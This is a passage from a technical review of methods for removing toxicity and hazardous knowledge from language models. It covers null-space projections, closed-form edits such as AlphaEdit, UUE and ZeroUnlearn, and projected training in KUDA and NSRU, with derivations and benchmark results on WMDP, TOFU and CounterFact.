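The classifier's mistakes therefore matter. When trained on 1,000 prompts from other sources, ToxEdit still made nearly all replies safe, but its Defense Locality fell from 95.4 to about 65. The higher score thus partly reflects training on the benchmark used for testing. ToxEdit also leaves the original matrix in the model, so anyone with the weights can restore the old behaviour by switching off the router.

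Neither method shows what a null-space constraint would do for a chat model, but their results suggest it would have to keep the edit from changing answers to harmless questions. DINM's penalty covers only one harmless question, and its edit affects nearly all the others. A projector built from many ordinary instructions would restrict the update directly, without a classifier to decide when to apply the update.

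### Whether the model can still recognise toxicity

Removing toxic directions from a model may also make it worse at moderating comments, explaining why a slur is offensive, or noticing that a user is being abusive. Uppaal and colleagues used a few sample replies to check whether ProFS removes whole concepts in this way. The edited Mistral 7B gave a history of a common swear word and explained why several slurs can be harmful, using the words themselves in both replies.

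These samples suggest that the edit leaves the concepts usable, but there are only two, with no score or comparison with the unedited model. Two other samples, in which the model responded to harmful requests written in polite language, came from a different edit based on general preferences, so they don't show whether the toxicity edit preserved recognition.

The algebra doesn't determine whether ProFS also weakens a model's ability to recognize abuse. ProFS leaves the word embeddings, attention weights and early layers unchanged, so the model can still represent a slur in the prompt and copy it into an answer. But a later layer might detect a text's tone from the same directions that the edit stops earlier MLP blocks from writing, in which case the edit would also make the model worse at recognizing abuse.

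Existing tools could measure whether an edited model can still recognise toxicity. A researcher could train a new linear probe on the edited model's activations and compare its accuracy with that of a probe on the original. ToxEdit's classifier could do the same for harmful requests. The most practical test would combine GLOSS with Self-Examination, since a model that can no longer recognise toxicity should rate its own answers less accurately after the edit. A probe alone would be less informative, because the activations may still contain information the model no longer uses.

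### Adding a retained-activation constraint

None of the four methods combines the deletion of a toxic subspace with a constraint based on retained activations. The combination is easy to write down. ProFS's update is $-P_{\text{toxic}}W$, and multiplying it on the right by the null-space projector $P$ gives

$$W'=W-P_{\text{toxic}}WP.$$

If a retained activation $k$ lies entirely in the protected subspace, then $Pk=0$ and its output stays the same, including any part along the toxic directions. For other activations, the toxic part of the output becomes

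$$P_{\text{toxic}}W'k=P_{\text{toxic}}W(I-P)k.$$

The edit therefore no longer guarantees, as ProFS does, that the matrix never writes along the toxic directions. The matrix can still do so when the activation has a component in the protected subspace. This may happen often, because insults share most of their grammar and much of their vocabulary with ordinary conversation. A strict threshold could leave much of the toxicity in place.

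Choosing the retain texts would give a developer more control over what the edit preserves. Moderation guidelines, dictionary entries for slurs and accounts of harassment discuss toxicity without being abusive. Including them would protect the activations the model uses for such discussion. The developer would then have to test whether abusive text produces activations different enough from the protected ones for the edit to remove toxicity.

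## Removing hazardous knowledge with a closed-form edit

ProFS and GLOSS work because toxicity shows up in a few output directions, which a developer can recognise by the words associated with them. Hazardous knowledge has no such recognisable directions, but a closed-form edit doesn't need them. The editor specifies which outputs the model should produce for the forget set, adds protection for the retain set, and solves for the weight change in one calculation. This calculation comes from AlphaEdit, a method built for correcting facts.

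### AlphaEdit's solution

AlphaEdit uses five matrices. Each column belongs to one token or one fact at the edited layer.

- $K_0$ holds the retained activations, from which the editor computes the null-space projector $P$.
- $K_1$ holds the activations of the facts to change.
- $V_1$ holds the new outputs wanted for those facts. To find each one, the editor keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the layer's output until the model gives the new answer.
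- $K_p$ holds the activations of facts changed in earlier rounds.
- $R=V_1-WK_1$ is the change in output that the edit should produce.

Fang and colleagues look for the update $D$ that minimises

$$\|DK_1-R\|^2+\|DK_p\|^2+\lambda\|D\|^2\quad\text{subject to } D=DP.$$

The first term fits the new facts, the second protects earlier edits, and the third, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the update small. At the minimum, no permitted change in $D$ can lower the sum, so the part of the gradient that lies in the free directions must be zero:

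$$(DK_1-R)K_1^\top P+DK_pK_p^\top P+\lambda D=0.$$

Collecting the terms in $D$ gives

$$D=RK_1^\top P\left(K_1K_1^\top P+K_pK_p^\top P+\lambda I\right)^{-1}.$$

The inverse exists for any $\lambda>0$, because the first two matrices in the bracket add up to one with no negative eigenvalues.

For a single fact with activation $k$ and wanted change $r$, and no earlier edits, the formula reduces to

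$$D=\frac{r\,(Pk)^\top}{\|Pk\|^2+\lambda},\qquad Dk=s\,r,\qquad s=\frac{\|Pk\|^2}{\|Pk\|^2+\lambda}.$$

The edit achieves a share $s$ of the wanted change. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, $s$ approaches 1 and $D$ approaches the shortest permitted update, which is used in the three-entry example with the hazardous activation $(1,0.6,0.8)$. If $\lambda$ were 1 in that example, the edit would achieve 67% of the wanted change with all three directions free, 50% with two and 39% with one.

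Solving under the constraint is different from solving first and projecting afterwards. The one-line version of AlphaEdit does the latter, multiplying another editor's finished update by $P$. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes AlphaEdit itself this way, and warns that the projection weakens an edit whose activation overlaps heavily with the protected subspace. In the example with one free direction and a negligible $\lambda$, projecting afterwards would achieve only 32% of the wanted change, while solving under the constraint would achieve all of it with a larger update.

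### The projector and the size penalty

AlphaEdit restricts both the direction of the update, through $P$, and its size, through $\lambda$. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, argue that AlphaEdit's results come mostly from the size penalty. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, AlphaEdit's default threshold protects only a few dozen of the 14,336 input directions, so $P$ is almost the identity matrix. Removing $P$ while keeping $\lambda$ hardly changed edit success or the scores on neighbouring facts. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.00001 to 10 greatly improved both. A lower threshold, which protects more directions, improved the scores on neighbouring facts but sharply reduced edit success.

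The protection also weakens over many rounds of editing. *BetaEdit* (2026) measures how far edits to Llama 3 8B shift the outputs on retained activations. The shift grew with successive AlphaEdit updates and often exceeded that of MEMIT, which has no projector. This may be because MEMIT penalises $\|DK_0\|^2$, so the penalty for changes along a direction grows with how much retained text uses it. AlphaEdit drops this term, so it penalises changes along a direction just below the threshold no more than changes along one that retained text never uses.

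These results come from fact editing, often with thousands of sequential edits, so they don't show that a projector is useless for unlearning. Removing the projector from UUE clearly damaged retained answers on TOFU, perhaps because UUE's threshold protects more directions or because it requires larger changes in output. Still, the fact-editing results mean that a method's use of a projector is weak evidence that the projector protects the model. An unlearning paper needs an ablation that removes $P$ and retunes $\lambda$.

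### Choosing a target when there is no new answer

Least squares needs a specific target $V_1$, but unlearning doesn't provide one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Editing as Unlearning* that unlearning requires only that the model's answer differ from the old one, and infinitely many outputs satisfy that requirement.

They choose a refusal, since a model that had never seen the fact should say that it doesn't know. Stock refusals picked at random produced less trustworthy answers, so for each question they have the model write a refusal that mentions the question's subject. Unlike an ordinary new fact, a refusal can be shared by many questions. Joining several questions into one prompt with one refusal let ROME and MEMIT handle longer forget sets.

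ZeroUnlearn, the few-example method, uses the end-of-text token instead, so the model learns to stop. *ZeroUnlearn* compares this target with "I don't know." and "Hello." on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. After the model had unlearned 50 facts from CounterFact, a set of short factual statements, the average probability of the old answer was 0.4% with the end-of-text token, 1.0% with "I don't know." and 0.2% with "Hello." On ZsRE, the three figures were 27.9%, 27.0% and 27.1%. All the differences are smaller than the variation between random samples of facts, so the choice of target has to depend on what users should see, which this score doesn't measure.

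UUE does not prescribe an answer. Wang and colleagues object that a fixed refusal pulls very different forget texts towards one point, which may distort the model more than necessary. Refusals are also impractical for WMDP's hazardous-knowledge forget set, which consists of papers and other documents with no questions to refuse, so Wang and colleagues had to leave refusal training and DPO out of their comparison on it.

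The disadvantage of UUE is that it doesn't control what the model writes instead. After UUE removed two invented authors from Phi-1.5B, the model answered one question with "I can't reliably the birthplace." and another with made-up book titles. A baseline trained on fixed refusals did no better, giving replies such as "I'm sorry sorry sorry" and an invented literary prize. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that several UUE answers are incoherent. A tailored refusal would be better for a public chatbot, if other tests show the knowledge is gone.

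### UUE and the opposite point

In each selected layer, UUE multiplies the MLP block's output $m=Wk$ by an adapter matrix $U$. This matrix starts as the identity, so it has no effect until the editor adds an update $E$. The matrix $M_f$ holds the MLP outputs for the forget set, and the projector $P$ now comes from the MLP outputs for the retain set.

The editor first constructs outputs that make the model more confident in the unwanted answer. For each output $m_i$, it finds a correction $\delta_i$ by gradient descent:

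$$\delta_i=\arg\min_\delta\big[-\log p(y\mid x;\ m_i\leftarrow m_i+\delta)\big],\qquad a_i=m_i+\delta_i.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the original answer, and the arrow means that the model runs with only this one output changed. AlphaEdit finds its new values with the same search, except that it strengthens the desired answer, while UUE strengthens the answer to be removed. The vectors $a_i$ form the columns of a matrix $A$.

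The obvious next step would be to push the adapter's outputs as far as possible from $A$, by minimising

$$-\|(I+E)M_f-A\|^2.$$

This loss has no minimum. If $E_0$ is any update that changes the forget outputs, then $tE_0$ moves them further away as $t$ grows, and the loss falls roughly in proportion to $t^2$. The projector doesn't prevent this, because it restricts the direction of the update but not its length. A penalty on the update's size helps only if it outweighs the gain from moving the outputs further away, and a penalty that strong may also make the removal less effective.

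UUE instead pulls the outputs towards the opposite points $-a_i$:

$$\min_{E=EP}\ \|(I+E)M_f+A\|^2+\lambda\|E\|^2.$$

Both terms are squares with a positive sign, so the loss cannot fall below zero, and the size penalty ensures that only one update reaches the minimum. In one dimension, suppose the output is 1 and the strengthened output is 1.5. Maximising the distance from 1.5 sends the output to infinity. Aiming for the opposite value, −1.5, instead gives $E=-2.5$ without the size penalty. With $\lambda=1$, the best update is $E=-1.25$, and the output becomes −0.25.

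The minimisation is AlphaEdit's problem with other matrices. The forget outputs $M_f$ replace $K_1$, the identity replaces $W$, the target $-A$ replaces $V_1$, and there are no earlier edits. The wanted change is therefore $-(M_f+A)$, and the solution is

$$E=-(M_f+A)M_f^\top P\left(M_fM_f^\top P+\lambda I\right)^{-1}.$$

For a single forget token, $m+\delta$ is the strengthened output, and the adapter turns $m$ into

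$$m-s\,(2m+\delta)=(1-2s)\,m-s\,\delta,$$

where $s$ is the same share as before, with $m$ in place of $k$. If little of $m$ lies outside the protected subspace, $s$ is small and the edit only weakens the original output. At $s=\tfrac12$ the term in $m$ disappears, and above that it changes sign. Hazardous text that shares most of its directions with Wikipedia would receive only the weak version, which may be one reason why UUE left Zephyr-7B's accuracy on hazardous biology above the level of guessing.

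The edit relies on the assumption that the opposite of an unwanted output is harmless. Reversing a vector doesn't reverse its meaning, and in Qwen3 it could turn a harmless value vector into a toxic one. Later layers also receive the residual stream, which carries information that never passed through the adapter.

On TOFU, the opposite target worked much better than maximising distance under the same projector. When Phi-1.5B was edited to forget ten authors, maximising distance left a ROUGE-L overlap of 0.61 with the forgotten answers and lowered the overlap with retained answers from 0.93 to 0.77. With the opposite target, UUE scored 0.40 on the forgotten answers and 0.91 on the retained ones.

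Pushing a model away from an answer can also lower its score below that of a model that never learned the answer. A Phi-1.5B model retrained without two of the authors still scored 0.44 on questions about them, because wrong answers can share words with the true ones, while UUE scored 0.32. TOFU's forget-quality test compares an unlearned model's outputs with those of the retrained model and gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two behaved alike. UUE scored 0.054 with two authors, the best of the methods compared, but 0.0000003 with ten. UUE therefore suppresses the answers effectively but does not reproduce the behaviour of a model that never learned them.

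### The low-rank variant and the cost of a solution

A full adapter has $d^2$ entries, where $d$ is the length of an MLP output. For Zephyr-7B, this means 16.8 million entries per layer. UUE-L, the low-rank variant, writes the update as

$$E=QBP,\qquad Q\in\mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\quad B\in\mathbb{R}^{r\times d},$$

and trains only $Q$ and $B$. With $r=32$, this leaves about 262,000 trainable entries, 64 times fewer. The targets and the projector stay the same. $B$ starts with random values and $Q$ with zeros, so the adapter initially does nothing, and the editor then alternates gradient steps on the two matrices.

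UUE-L therefore has no closed form. It also has no guarantee of a single best solution, because the loss is no longer convex when $Q$ and $B$ vary together. The two methods gave similar results. UUE removed slightly more hazardous knowledge from Phi-1.5B, and UUE-L did slightly better on Zephyr-7B.

The closed form saves less time than it appears to. Each layer needs on the order of $d^2n_r$ operations to build the covariance matrix from $n_r$ retain tokens, $d^3$ to decompose it, and $d^2n_f+d^3$ to compute the update from $n_f$ forget tokens. Finding the targets also requires repeated passes through the model. When Wang and colleagues timed the removal of two authors from Phi-1.5B, the final update took 5.5% of the total time. Computing the projector and the targets took most of it, although UUE was still faster than every fine-tuning method they compared it with. A developer can reuse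 the projector for later requests, but finding the targets takes longer as the forget set grows.

### ZeroUnlearn and the deletion of forget outputs

A developer could multiply UUE's adapter $U$ into the MLP matrix $W$ to get a new matrix $UW$ of the same size. ZeroUnlearn makes an edit of this form directly, $W'=DW$, but requires the outputs of $D$ to be orthogonal to the original forget outputs.

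The editor collects activations $K_f$ for the forget set, together with the original outputs $M_f=WK_f$ and neutral target outputs $M_n$. It also collects activations $K_0$ and outputs $M_0=WK_0$ for 100,000 samples of general text. A singular value decomposition of $M_f^\top$ gives the directions that the forget outputs span. If these are the columns of $V$, then

$$P_{\text{forget}}=VV^\top,\qquad D=(I-P_{\text{forget}})\tilde D,$$

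and $M_f^\top D=0$ whatever $\tilde D$ is. The editor chooses $\tilde D$ by minimising

$$\|DWK_f-M_n\|^2+\|DWK_0-M_0\|^2+\|\tilde DW-W\|^2.$$

The first term steers the forget set to the neutral target, the second preserves the general outputs, and the third limits the change in the weights. Least squares fits each output direction separately, so the solution is the ordinary one with the forget directions deleted:

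$$D=(I-P_{\text{forget}})(M_nK_f^\top+M_0K_0^\top+W)W^\top\big(W(B+I)W^\top\big)^{-1},$$

where $B=K_fK_f^\top+K_0K_0^\top$. Substituting $M_0=WK_0$ and using $(I-P_{\text{forget}})M_f=0$ turns this into a form that is easier to interpret:

$$W'=(I-P_{\text{forget}})W+(I-P_{\text{forget}})M_nT,$$
$$T=K_f^\top W^\top\big(W(B+I)W^\top\big)^{-1}W.$$

The first part of $W'$ is ProFS's edit, with the forget outputs in place of the toxic directions. The second part produces the neutral target for activations that resemble the forget set.

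The deletion applies to every input, since $M_f^\top W'k=0$ for any activation $k$. Suppose the only forget output is $(3,4)$, which points along $(0.6,0.8)$. A retained output of $(5,0)$ has a component of 3 in that direction, and the deletion turns it into $(3.2,-2.4)$. The retention term cannot restore the missing component, because no permitted $D$ can produce it. Any retained output that has a component along a forget direction therefore loses that component, although *ZeroUnlearn* says that the method avoids the trade-off between forgetting and preserving ability.

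Unlike ProFS, ZeroUnlearn also doesn't centre the forget outputs, so it may delete part of the frequent-word direction. But perplexity on Llama 3.2 3B rose only from 12.9 to 13.1 after edits to remove 50 facts, perhaps because ZeroUnlearn edits just three layers.

*ZeroUnlearn*'s choice of layers adds to the doubts about causal tracing. The effects at the last token of a fact's subject were strongest in the early layers, but editing those layers seriously harmed general ability. *ZeroUnlearn* instead edits middle layers, where the effects at the last token of the prompt were strongest.

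### Small and large forget sets

Each fact adds one column to $M_f$, so an edit for $n$ facts deletes at most $n$ directions. MLP outputs in Llama 3.2 3B have 3,072 entries, so an edit can delete up to 1.6% of the directions for 50 facts and about a third for 1,000. The damage appears well before every direction is deleted. The model's score on neighbouring facts was 20.6% when the edit targeted 10 CounterFact facts, 14.9% for 50 and 12.2% for 1,000. Removal also became less complete, with the average probability of the old answer rising from 0.4% for 50 facts to 6.7% for 1,000.

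The early loss is consistent with how the edit works, because CounterFact's neighbouring questions are about other subjects with the same answer. If the editor makes a model forget that the Space Needle is in Seattle by deleting the output direction for "Seattle", the model also loses that direction for other Seattle landmarks.

For larger forget sets, ZeroUnlearn-GD adds an update to $W$ and moves the guarantee to the retain set. The update satisfies $D=DP$, with $P$ computed from $K_0$ as in AlphaEdit, and minimises

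$$\|M_f^\top(W+D)K_f\|^2+\|(W+D)K_f-M_n\|^2+\|D\|^2.$$

Orthogonality to the old outputs is now a penalty that applies only to forget activations. Setting the permitted part of the gradient to zero gives

$$SDG+D=Z,$$

with $S=M_fM_f^\top+I$, $G=PK_fK_f^\top P$ and $Z=(M_nK_f^\top-SWK_fK_f^\top)P$. The unknown $D$ has a matrix on each side, so a single inverse of the usual size won't isolate it. *ZeroUnlearn* therefore stacks all the entries of $D$ into one long vector. This gives a closed form, but solving it takes on the order of $d^6$ operations, and even with $d=1{,}000$ the matrix to invert would have $10^{12}$ entries. ZeroUnlearn-GD uses gradient descent instead, which can still reach the best solution because the loss is convex.

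That cost is avoidable. If $S$ has eigenvalues $\sigma_i$ and $G$ has eigenvalues $g_j$, rewriting the equation in terms of their eigenvectors separates it into one small equation per entry:

$$\hat D_{ij}=\frac{\hat Z_{ij}}{\sigma_ig_j+1}.$$

Computing the closed-form edit takes two eigendecompositions and a few matrix products, which is comparable to building the projector. It is therefore feasible for large forget sets, but it would reach the same minimum as gradient descent and so have the same side effects.

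### ZeroUnlearn's results

The tests used Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-4B. The few-example tests removed 50 facts at a time, with results averaged over ten random samples. The larger tests removed 1,000 facts with ZeroUnlearn-GD. In the table, "old answer" is the average probability of the answer to be forgotten, and "neighbours" is accuracy on related facts the model should keep. Both are percentages.

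| Model and dataset | Facts | Measure | Original | AlphaEdit | ZeroUnlearn or ZeroUnlearn-GD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, CounterFact | 50 | Old answer | 14.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| | | Neighbours | 12.8 | 12.5 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, ZsRE | 50 | Old answer | 30.6 | 28.5 | 25.4 |
| | | Neighbours | 27.7 | 27.8 | 27.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, CounterFact | 1,000 | Old answer | 22.1 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| | | Neighbours | 20.6 | 15.7 | 12.4 |
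| Llama 3.2 3B, ZsRE | 1,000 | Old answer | 33.8 | 27.7 | 25.3 |
| | | Neighbours | 29.6 | 28.0 | 25.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CounterFact | 1,000 | Old answer | 27.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| | | Neighbours | 23.4 | 15.5 | 13.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ZsRE | 1,000 | Old answer | 40.7 | 33.5 | 31.4 |
| | | Neighbours | 31.6 | 30.6 | 29.6 |

ZeroUnlearn reduced the probability of the old answer furthest in every row, but its lead over AlphaEdit on CounterFact is small and comes with more damage to neighbouring facts. On Qwen3-4B, it removed the last 0.6 points of that probability but lost 3.1 more points on neighbouring facts than AlphaEdit did. Its clearest advantage on CounterFact is with rephrased questions, where the old answer's probability after 1,000 removals from Llama 3.2 3B was 5.1%, compared with 10.2% for AlphaEdit.

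On ZsRE, both methods left most of the original probability in place. Some of it might remain after any edit, because the rest of a long answer is often easy to predict once the first word is given. Results were similar on RWKU, a benchmark of knowledge about real people, where ZeroUnlearn lowered Llama 3.2 3B's score from about 39% to between 34% and 36%. The claim of complete erasure therefore depends only on the CounterFact results.

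The neutral target contributed little. Without it, the old answer's probability on ZsRE after 50 removals was 30.0% instead of 27.9% on Llama 3.2 3B, 36.0% instead of 32.7% on Llama 3.1 8B, and 25.6% instead of 25.4% on Qwen3-4B. These gaps are no larger than the variation between samples, so most of the reduction in probability seems to come from the deletion.

The edit preserved general ability better than neighbouring facts. After few-example unlearning, Llama 3.2 3B performed about as well as the original on MMLU and five language tasks. *ZeroUnlearn* plots the MLP outputs for forgotten facts and finds that they form a cluster well apart from the original outputs, whereas the outputs after AlphaEdit overlap with the originals. This separation is weak evidence of erasure, because ZeroUnlearn's edit forces the new outputs at that layer to be orthogonal to the old ones.

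Applying ZeroUnlearn to hazardous knowledge would first require converting texts, such as a virology paper, into lists of simple facts. Every fact in the method's tests has a subject, a relation and a short answer, and the method reads its activation at the last token of the subject. A list for one paper could easily run to thousands of facts, far more than the few dozen for which the closed-form version works best. The full procedure took about two minutes for 10 facts and more than three hours for 1,000, almost all of it spent extracting activations and targets and editing the layers in turn.

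## Removing hazardous knowledge by training with projected updates

A closed-form edit needs a target output for every forget token. The alternative is to train the model on a forget loss, as in ordinary fine-tuning, but project every update before applying it:

$$W\leftarrow W-\eta\,GP,\qquad G=\nabla_W\mathcal L,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $P$ the null-space projector. A sum of updates of the form $GP$ has the same form. After any number of steps, the total change $D$ therefore still satisfies $D=DP$, and the bound on retained outputs still applies.

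Training works with any loss that has a gradient, so the forget set can consist of whole papers rather than short facts. The projection also adds little time. One epoch of KUDA on Zephyr-7B took about six minutes with it and four and a half without.

### Conflicts of direction

Fine-tuning usually preserves performance on benign text by minimizing a weighted sum of a forget loss and a retain loss, $\mathcal L_f+\alpha\mathcal L_r$. Fang and colleagues argue that no choice of $\alpha$ can resolve a conflict between the two losses, because the conflict comes from the direction of the retain gradient and $\alpha$ changes only its size.

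A layer with two weights illustrates the argument. Suppose benign text uses only the first weight, so that $\mathcal L_r=\delta_1^2$, where $\delta_1$ is that weight's change from its original value. Suppose also that the forget loss keeps pushing the two weights along $(-1,2)$. Each training step then moves them by

$$\eta\,(-1-2\alpha\delta_1,\;2).$$

At the start $\delta_1=0$ and the retain loss has zero gradient, so the first step goes along $(-1,2)$ whatever $\alpha$ is. The first weight then drifts until the forget and retain pushes on it cancel, at $\delta_1=-1/(2\alpha)$. The remaining error is 0.5 for $\alpha=1$ and 0.1 for $\alpha=5$. A larger $\alpha$ reduces the error but never to zero. Stable training also requires a learning rate below $1/\alpha$, so a larger $\alpha$ slows the change in the second weight, the only one that can change without harming benign text. The forget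 push $(-1,2)$ and the retain push $(1,0)$ stay 117° apart for every $\alpha$.

A projection sets the first entry of the forget push to zero. The weights then move along $(0,2)$ and $\delta_1$ stays at zero, so the retain loss has no change in $\delta_1$ to undo.

The argument slightly overstates the problem with weighting the two losses. If changing the second weight alone can minimize the forget loss, that loss's gradient on the first weight shrinks, and the retain loss eventually moves the first weight back. But unlearning runs are often too short for this to happen, and a forget loss based on gradient ascent has no minimum.

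### KUDA's losses

KUDA compares the hidden state $h(x)$ after the last edited layer with the same state $h_0(x)$ in the original model. Its forget loss lowers their cosine similarity $\kappa(x)$:

$$\mathcal L_f=-\frac2\beta\,\mathbb E_{x\sim D_f}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta(1-\kappa(x))\big)\Big],\qquad \kappa(x)=\cos\big(h(x),h_0(x)\big),$$

where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. The form comes from NPO, with a similarity between hidden states in place of a ratio of answer probabilities. RMU drives hazardous text towards one fixed point, whereas KUDA only drives it away from where it was.

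Differentiating the loss shows what $\beta$ does. Each example's push against similarity carries the factor

$$\frac{2}{1+e^{\beta(1-\kappa)}},$$

which is 1 when the two states point the same way. By the time they are at right angles, the factor has fallen only to 0.95 for $\beta=0.1$, but to 0.24 for $\beta=2$. A small $\beta$ therefore makes removal more aggressive. Fang and colleagues describe the aim as moving the similarity from 1 to 0, but the loss keeps falling until the similarity reaches −1, so nothing stops the states from turning past a right angle.

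In exact arithmetic, the loss also has zero gradient at the start of training, because the two states are equal and their cosine similarity is at its maximum. Rounding errors or other small differences have to move the model off that point before training can proceed.

The retain loss is the distance between the new and original states on benign text:

$$\mathcal L_r=\mathbb E_{x\sim D_r}\big\|h(x)-h_0(x)\big\|_2.$$

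KUDA adds the two losses without weighting them. In each of the four selected layers, it computes the gradient of the sum with respect to the MLP output matrix $W$, multiplies it by that layer's projector, and updates only that matrix. The loss is computed at the last of the four layers, so the earlier matrices are updated through their effect on that layer.

The projection also removes most of the retain loss's gradient. A retained token with activation $k$ contributes a gradient of the form $gk^\top$, where $g$ is the gradient at the output of $W$. After projection this becomes $g(Pk)^\top$, which is close to zero because $k$ lies almost entirely in the protected subspace. The retain loss can therefore correct the weights only along directions in which activations from benign text are small. The projector already provides most of the protection, which may be why KUDA does not use $\alpha$.

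### KUDA's two-stage tuning

The threshold controls where KUDA may change the weights, and $\beta$ controls how strongly. Fang and colleagues fix $\beta$ at 0.1 while they search for the stability boundary, then set the threshold and try $\beta=0.1$, 1 and 2.

The removal score that guides the first stage compares the model's accuracy $a$ in each domain with its original accuracy $a_0$:

$$F=\frac{a_0-\max(a,25)}{a_0-25}.$$

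The overall score is the harmonic mean of $F$ for biology and cybersecurity, so a method cannot do well by removing knowledge of only one. Zephyr-7B ended with 0.87 for biology and 0.90 for cybersecurity. Its overall score of 0.89 is slightly below the 0.9 that defines the boundary in the first stage, because the second stage weakened the forget loss.

The final $\beta$ was 2 for Zephyr-7B, 1 for Qwen3-8B and 0.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen3-8B also needed a learning rate ten times that of the other two, so a new model still requires some tuning with this procedure.

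### The measured gradient angles

To test whether the two losses conflict, Fang and colleagues recorded the angle between the losses' gradients over 600 training steps with RMU and KUDA. An angle above 90° means that a step that lowers one loss raises the other. The researchers replaced WikiText with harmless text on subjects close to the hazardous ones, which makes a conflict more likely, and tuned the methods to remove about the same amount of hazardous knowledge.

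RMU's angles were mostly between 90° and 120°, especially early and midway through training, while KUDA's stayed around 90°. This difference matches the two-weight example, in which the retain loss starts to oppose the forget loss once the weights have drifted along a protected direction.

However, two unrelated directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so an angle of 90° is unremarkable. KUDA's angles suggest that its losses do not systematically conflict. Fang and colleagues credit both the projection and the choice of loss for this, but the angles don't show which is responsible.

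In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues separated the two by combining each method's loss with either a weighted retain loss or the projection. They ran all four combinations on WMDP, again with closely related retain text, and on the Harry Potter task, with the fan wiki as the retain set. Lower forget scores and higher retain scores are better.

| Task | Loss | Protection | Forget score | Retain score |
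|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | RMU | Weighting | 28.2 | 51.9 |
| | RMU | Projection | 27.5 | 51.2 |
| | KUDA | Weighting | 28.6 | 52.5 |
| | KUDA | Projection | 27.4 | 55.5 |
| Harry Potter | RMU | Weighting | 30.9 | 58.4 |
| | RMU | Projection | 34.6 | 53.6 |
| | KUDA | Weighting | 31.7 | 56.0 |
| | KUDA | Projection | 32.5 | 63.1 |

The projection clearly improved retention with KUDA's loss. With RMU's loss, it made almost no difference on WMDP and worsened both scores on the Harry Potter task. This suggests that conflicting directions are only part of the problem, since otherwise the projection should have helped with both losses.

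Fang and colleagues conclude that the projection needs a suitable loss. One possible reason is that RMU moves activations to a particular distant point. A projected update can do this only through the free part of each activation, so it must be larger and does more damage along the directions just below the threshold. KUDA allows any change of direction, so it can use whichever needs the smallest update.

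The size of KUDA's gain is also a little uncertain, because the paper gives KUDA's MMLU score with this retain text as 55.5% in one place and 54.5% in another. Its advantage over weighting is therefore between two and three points.

### NSRU and projected adapters

NSRU, which Ju and colleagues published in June 2026, builds the projector into the weights that it trains. Where ordinary LoRA adds a product $BA$ of two thin matrices to $W$, NSRU adds

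$$\Delta W=s\,BAP,$$

where $s$ is a fixed scale and training changes only $A$ and $B$. The adapter receives only the part of its input that lies outside the protected subspace.

In NSRU, any values of $A$ and $B$ give a permitted update, so the optimizer cannot break the constraint. This is a practical advantage over projecting gradients, because Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, rescales each gradient entry separately, which can undo an earlier projection. Suppose the only free direction is $(1,2)$ and the projected gradient is also $(1,2)$. Adam's first step divides each entry by its own size and moves along $(1,1)$, which has a component in the protected direction $(2,-1)$. A method that projects gradients should therefore project Adam's finished update.

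Unlike KUDA, NSRU trains towards a written reply. An external language model writes a safe answer $y^+$ to each forget query in advance. The answer opens with a short statement of why the query is off limits, followed by the refusal itself. For a TOFU question about the profession of an invented author's father, the opening classifies the question as a request for personal family information, and the refusal then offers to discuss literary themes instead. The loss has three parts:

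$$\mathcal L=\ell(y^+\mid x)-\lambda_f\,\ell(y^-\mid x)+\lambda_r\,\ell(y_r\mid x_r).$$

Here $\ell$ is the average negative log-probability per token, $y^-$ is the old answer to the forget query $x$, and $y_r$ is the correct answer to a retained query $x_r$. The first term trains the model to give the safe answer, the second penalises the old one, and the third preserves retained answers. The second term amounts to gradient ascent on the old answer's loss and has no lower bound, so NSRU relies on the other terms and a maximum of 300 training steps to limit its effect.

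#### The first-order argument

Ju and colleagues argue that the projector protects retained text without preventing the model from learning the new answers. For small updates, the change in the model's output scores is approximately

$$\Delta z(x)\approx\sum_l J_l(x)\,\Delta W_l\,h_l(x)=\sum_l s_l\,J_l(x)\,B_lA_l\,P_lh_l(x),$$

where $h_l$ is the input to adapted matrix $l$ and $J_l$ measures how strongly the output scores respond to that matrix's output. If the protected subspace captures a retained input well, $P_lh_l$ is small and so is the change.

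For a forget query, let $q$ be the gradient, at one matrix's output, of the model's preference for the safe answer over the old one. The update $\Delta W=\varepsilon\,q(Ph)^\top$ is permitted, and it raises that preference by about

$$q^\top\Delta W\,h=\varepsilon\,\|q\|^2\,\|Ph\|^2.$$

This is positive whenever both $q$ and $Ph$ are nonzero, so the model can move towards the safe answer if the query has some component in the free space. The argument covers only one query and a small step. A single update may not work for all queries, and a query with a tiny free component would need a large update, for which the approximation may fail.

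The protection depends on how well the subspace is estimated, and NSRU's estimate is rather coarse. Ju and colleagues record one activation per retained text, at the last token of the prompt for TOFU and of the sequence for WMDP. They then protect at most 128 directions, out of 4,096 for the inputs to the models' attention blocks. But the adapter acts at every token, and activations at other tokens may use directions that the last token's activation does not.

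#### Attention in the later layers

NSRU adapts all four attention matrices in the last 16 layers and does not change the MLP blocks, which is nearly the reverse of KUDA. Fang and colleagues found that adding attention to KUDA's edit severely damaged Zephyr-7B, but NSRU lowered the same model's accuracy on hazardous biology from 63.6% to 27.3% while MMLU fell only from 57.7% to 56.5%. Attention can evidently be edited without such damage, at least with a projected adapter and a written target.

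The choice of layers probably reflects what each method trains the model to do. KUDA disrupts the representation of hazardous text in the layers thought to store facts. NSRU trains the model to give a different reply, which later layers could produce even if earlier layers still retrieve the fact.

#### What each component contributes

Ju and colleagues removed NSRU's components one at a time. They tested on TOFU rather than hazardous knowledge, training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to forget ten of the benchmark's 200 invented authors. In the table, "extraction" measures how much of the old answer the model reproduces exactly when given its beginning. "Retained answers" and "safe answers" measure word overlap with the intended replies, and "utility" combines scores on the remaining authors, real authors and world facts. All four scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better for all except extraction.

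| Version | Extraction | Retained answers | Utility | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
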